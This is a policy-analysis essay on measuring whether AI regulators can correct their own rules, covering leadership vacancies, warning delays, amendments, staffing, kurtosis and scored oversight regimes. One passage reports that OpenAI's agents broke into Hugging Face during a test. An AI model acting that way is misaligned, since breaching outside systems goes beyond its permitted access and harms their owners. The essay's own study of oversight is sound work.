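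The time that senior technical posts stay vacant is worth recording alongside budgets and staff numbers, which don't measure whether anyone is in charge. The American centre's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the EU's Office had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

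Staff counts mislead because people with the same job title can do very different work. Five engineers who can test an unreleased model may notice more problems than forty who can only read reports about it. AI tools could let a small team check far more material, but the team would then depend on the technology it supervises. A count of completed evaluations would help show what the staff can do.

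### Deciding: how long warnings wait

The most direct measure of slow decisions is the time from a warning to a change in the rule. In the Dutch case, this time ranged from 14 months to more than eight years. Researchers can date the warning from an ombudsman's report, an audit, a court judgment or a reported incident, and the change from the official journal that publishes the new rule.

Averaging only the warnings that led to changes understates how long officials take to respond. Suppose officials received ten warnings five years ago. Four led to changes, after 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, and the other six have not led to any. The average for those four is 12 months, but the median wait for all ten is at least five years. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their methods for including unfinished cases would work here too.

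In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced against the breach, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). By early October, some members of the European Parliament had proposed liability provisions to address gaps in the Act. The case is still open, and the wait for a correction should be counted from July, whether or not legislators ever change the exemption.

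A government that rewrote its rules after every alarming headline would score very well on speed, even though some warnings are mistaken. Analysts can also change the result by choosing a different starting date. The Dutch delay over nationality looks much longer when measured from the deputy ombudsman's questions in 2013 than from the complaint to the data protection authority in 2017. Whoever collects the data should decide in advance what counts as a warning, for instance any written criticism from a court, auditor or ombudsman.

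### Deciding: how many adverse findings change anything

A second measure of a regulator's decisions is the share of adverse findings that lead to any change. Some audit offices track something similar. The US Government Accountability Office keeps a public list of its recommendations and checks what share of them agencies have carried out after four years, which is usually around three-quarters. No AI regulator has a comparable record yet, partly because most have made few formal findings.

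An agency can improve its score without correcting much. If an audit finds that its tests miss discrimination, the agency might only add a paragraph to its guidance. Auditors who want a good record may also recommend only what they expect agencies to accept. It helps to count changes to duties, tests or enforcement decisions separately from changes to wording.

The share of adverse findings that led to change is a useless measure if nobody publishes those findings. On 26 June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that the American centre had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That report was slightly overstated, because NIST has since listed the centre's draft guidance on evaluations and an item on a Chinese model released in August.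 But if the centre keeps its findings on American frontier models private, outsiders can't tell whether it found problems or whether anyone acted on them. Any report of the share therefore has to include the number of published findings.

### Carrying out: amendments that only move dates

Legislators can often agree to postpone a rule even when they can't agree on how to fix it. If a growing share of amendments changes only dates, legislators may have lost the ability to change the substance. This share is easy to measure because amending laws are public and short enough to classify by hand.

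There are too few amendments to show a trend in the share that change only dates. One of Colorado's two changes to its 2024 law only delayed it, and the second replaced it. One of Utah's two changes only extended the life of its AI office, and the second revised the office's duties. The EU has made one major amendment to the AI Act, which changed duties and supervision as well as dates, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* shows.

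The EU's count of zero dates-only laws makes it look better than it should, because one substantial clause takes a whole law out of that category. If we count individual provisions instead, four of the amendment's twelve main changes moved a date. Neither count weights changes by importance, and the sixteen-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems probably matters more to the people affected than several of the changes to duties.

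Delaying a duty can be the right decision, but if legislators postpone it a second time for the same reason, they have failed to use the first delay to solve the problem.

### Carrying out: rules against staff

Governments usually find it easier to pass a rule than to hire people to apply it. Political scientists call the resulting build-up policy accumulation. Xavier Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues compared social and environmental policies in 21 rich democracies over more than 40 years (*American Political Science Review*, 2024) and found that governments produce more policies than their administrations can implement. The gap was smaller where the people who write policies also had some responsibility for implementing them, and where implementers could easily raise problems with the writers.

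To apply this to AI, researchers could track the number of duties an agency enforces and the number of staff who enforce them. If duties grow by 60% while staff grow by 20%, each employee has a third more duties than before:

1.60 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.33

How much the EU's AI Office has grown depends on the baseline. Its staff has more than doubled from about 60 people in May 2024, but barely exceeds the 140 posts the Commission planned that month. Its duties have also grown, and the 2024 plan could not have allowed for the supervision that the Digital Omnibus added.

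National authorities started further behind. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both authorities the Act requires, and that 14 had named none by the deadline.

A count of duties is hard to interpret, because one requirement to evaluate a frontier model can take more work than a hundred requirements to file a form. More rules can also make enforcement easier, as when a new law gives inspectors a right of access they previously had to negotiate. Workload per person, such as the number of open cases per investigator, is a better measure if an agency records it.

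### Counting the approaches in use

To measure the diversity of policy options, researchers can borrow a formula that ecologists and political scientists use, the effective number:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If governments use four approaches equally, each has a share of 0.25. The squares of these shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number of approaches is the inverse of that sum, 4. If one approach has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the squares add up to 0.73 and the effective number is about 1.4, so the system behaves almost as if it had only one approach, even though all four are still in use.

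In the United States, 96.2% of authorised medical AI devices went through the 510(k) pathway. The effective number of authorisation pathways is therefore about 1.1 out of a possible 3, though De Novo's share is bound to be small in any case.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a separate approach. California, New York and Illinois each have a statute on frontier models, so counting statutes would give an effective number of 3. All three rely on safety frameworks written by the developer, so the number would be 1 if designs were counted instead. Illinois's audit requirement might justify a number in between. The FDA's system would look extremely diverse if every predicate counted as an approach.

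The formula also counts only approaches that governments are using, so it omits an alternative that a legislature could adopt next year but includes one that a few places use badly. The effective number may fall because governments have found something that works and dropped the rest. Before treating a fall as a loss, researchers need to check whether anyone compared the approaches before the others were dropped, and whether a government could still find the staff to return to an abandoned one.

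### Friction and sudden jumps

Political scientists have a more ambitious measure of how hard policy is to change. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policies often stay nearly the same for years and then change abruptly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and changing a policy takes agreement among many people. Pressure therefore builds until it overcomes this resistance, or friction, and the policy changes sharply.

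Friction of this sort affects the distribution of policy changes. If officials adjusted a policy a little whenever conditions changed, most changes would be moderate. With strong friction, there are many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and not much in between. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean change)²]²

Raising the differences to the fourth power gives the largest changes a lot of weight. A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. If an agency's budget rises by 1% in each of 50 years and falls by 1% in each of another 50, the kurtosis is 1. If the budget instead stays the same for 98 years, rises by 10% in one year and falls by 10% in another, the kurtosis is 50.

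Budgets suit this method because governments set them every year and record them in money. In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared 15 sets of American data, including budgets, other policy decisions, election results and stock market returns. All had more kurtosis than a bell curve, and it was generally higher in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. In 2009, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same mix of small changes and occasional large jumps in the budgets of many Western democracies, in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Local budgets were less prone to jumps than national ones.

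AI rules are too young for this measure. With only three yearly changes, the formula gives 1.5 whatever their sizes, or no answer if all three are identical. The result will therefore be uninformative even in August 2027, when the AI Act will first have three full years of data. Budget researchers get around the problem by combining dozens of spending categories over several decades. Rules also lack a natural unit, so there is no way to calculate the percentage by which a ban on sexual deepfakes changed the AI Act.

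The budgets of AI agencies could provide usable data sooner. Raising the American centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million would be an increase of about 155%, but one jump in a new agency's budget may just mean the agency is growing. Even with enough data, high kurtosis alone would not be evidence of lock-in, because requiring unanimous votes can also cause long pauses and sudden jumps.

### Scoring oversight regimes

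Rost instead rates whole systems of oversight, judging each of six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on the same six criteria. These are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination (whether the people affected can challenge decisions), subsidiarity (whether the right level of government is in charge) and resilience.

The table lists five of the arrangements in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, with the ratings that come closest to measuring corrective capacity. The sixth, international nuclear inspection, is included only as an analogy.

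| Arrangement | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Questions rated strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that advises American judges on sentencing | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
| FDA rules for medical AI | Strong | Strong | Strained | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | Strained | 4 |
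| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing | 6 |

Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain most consistently, while corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on good institutional design. Rost reasons that a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how it works, but people can't judge the reasons for a decision they don't understand. If this is right, governments can partly improve their ability to correct AI systems without waiting for better ways to understand them.

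The paper acknowledges that one person devised the framework and gave all the ratings. It also acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable AI are the newest and weakest, so six cases can't separate the effect of powerful AI from the effect of immature institutions. Rost marks three ratings as borderline, two of them for the AI Act. If another analyst moved both from adequate to strained, the Act would have five weak ratings and look worse than the British institute, and the apparent increase in strain with more capable AI would be much less clear.

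The main difficulty in measuring corrective capacity is that Rost's corrigibility question covers whether outsiders can correct or stop an AI system, not whether a government can correct its own rules. The FDA gets the highest rating because it can order recalls and approve changes in advance, yet Congress kept the 510(k) process after the Institute of Medicine advised replacing it. A regulator can therefore rate highly for removing faulty products even when attempts to change the rules it applies have failed.

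The ratings also describe one moment, so they can't show decline. Repeating them every two years would help, especially if the raters didn't know the earlier ratings. Rost also calls for several independent raters, which would help with borderline cases. With these changes, the six questions would be a useful check on the numerical measures, which barely capture whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it.

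### Can more procedure mean less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that regulatory pressure can increase formal governance while weakening control in organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Formal governance means visible structures such as ethics committees, policies and audit procedures, and control means the ability to change an AI system, limit its use or stop it. If the hypothesis is right, counting rules and committees could miss a loss of control.

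Frimpong describes four ways a system could lose its capacity to correct itself. Responsibility may spread across so many departments that nobody clearly has the power to act. Organisations may create committees that look responsible but can't veto anything. They may come to depend on outside suppliers for both the AI and the tools that check it, while remaining accountable for the results. And each extra layer of approval may slow the response when something goes wrong.

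Suppose a bank's lending system starts refusing far too many applicants. The compliance department thinks the legal department should decide what to do, the legal department wants a report from the data team, and the data team needs information from the supplier. Every department follows the new procedures, and the problem continues for three weeks, whereas before those procedures one manager might have switched the system off the same afternoon.

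The explanation is plausible, but Frimpong presents no data. One of the six propositions is also nearly circular. It predicts that organisations with many formal structures and little concentrated authority are more likely to experience inversion, but inversion largely consists of having many formal structures and little effective authority. Reliance on suppliers may have little to do with regulation, since many organisations buy AI because they can't build it themselves.

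Large banks with complicated AI probably face more rules and also find their systems harder to control, so a simple comparison between organisations would show more rules alongside less control even if the rules helped. A better test would follow similar organisations before and after a new rule that applied to only some of them. Researchers could measure control by running a drill in which a system appears to malfunction and timing how long staff take to stop it. Frimpong suggests combining several indicators into an index, but has not built one.

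*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes a related argument about regulation as a whole. Companies adapt to the categories in a law, so compliance can rise while harm moves to places that regulators don't watch. This paper is also conceptual, so it adds another possible mechanism but no evidence about how common the problem is.

Some procedures clearly increase control. For example, a formal process gives FDA reviewers the power to put an application on hold. Frimpong recommends giving the people who oversee AI a real veto and direct access to technical information. Measures of control should therefore count overseers' powers and how often they use them, and give less weight to the number of committees.

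The hypothesis could apply to regulators too. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, and its acting director also runs NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to them. That could leave nobody with clear authority over a disputed test result. Some people quoted by ABC News think the move could bring the centre more influence and money by putting it closer to the president. The arrangement is an example of divided authority, but it doesn't support the rest of Frimpong's hypothesis, because more procedure did not cause it.

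### Reading the measures together

Any of these measures can be wrong by itself, because the same reading can have opposite meanings. A rule that nobody has amended for ten years may be locked in, or it may be working well. Legislators who amend a rule every year may be learning quickly, or each new majority may be undoing the last one's work and leaving companies unable to plan. Unanswered warnings help distinguish these cases. People are probably satisfied with a stable rule if it attracts few serious complaints and independent tests show that it works, but probably not if warnings accumulate while the rule stays the same.

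Five measures would cover the three steps of correction and the supply of alternatives without asking too much of a small agency.

| Measure, taken every year | Sign of decline | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisive company claims that an outsider has checked | Falls | The regulator moved its checks to the riskiest claims |
| Technical staff compared with duties | Duties grow faster for several years | Better tools or simpler duties reduced the work |
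| Median wait from warning to rule change, including open cases | Lengthens | Recent warnings were weaker or harder to resolve |
| Share of adverse findings that change more than a date or wording | Falls | The regulator had already fixed the serious problems |
| Effective number of approaches in use | Falls towards 1 | Governments compared the alternatives and chose the best |

An audit office or a university should collect the figures, because an agency that grades itself has a reason to choose flattering definitions. Whoever collects them should also publish the raw numbers behind each share, since a share can stay the same even when it is based on far fewer findings.

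The clearest pattern of decline would be longer waits, fewer real changes and fewer usable alternatives over several years, despite continued warnings. The Dutch authorities showed much of this pattern before 2019.

A system that no longer detects problems is harder to recognise, because some of the other measures then improve. Fewer independent checks produce fewer adverse findings, which officials can deal with quickly. The regulator might then report that it had resolved every problem it found. A fall in independent checking or in published findings should therefore count as a warning even when every other measure looks good. The American centre's silence about its frontier tests is one such warning, although the plan to more than double its budget is an encouraging sign.
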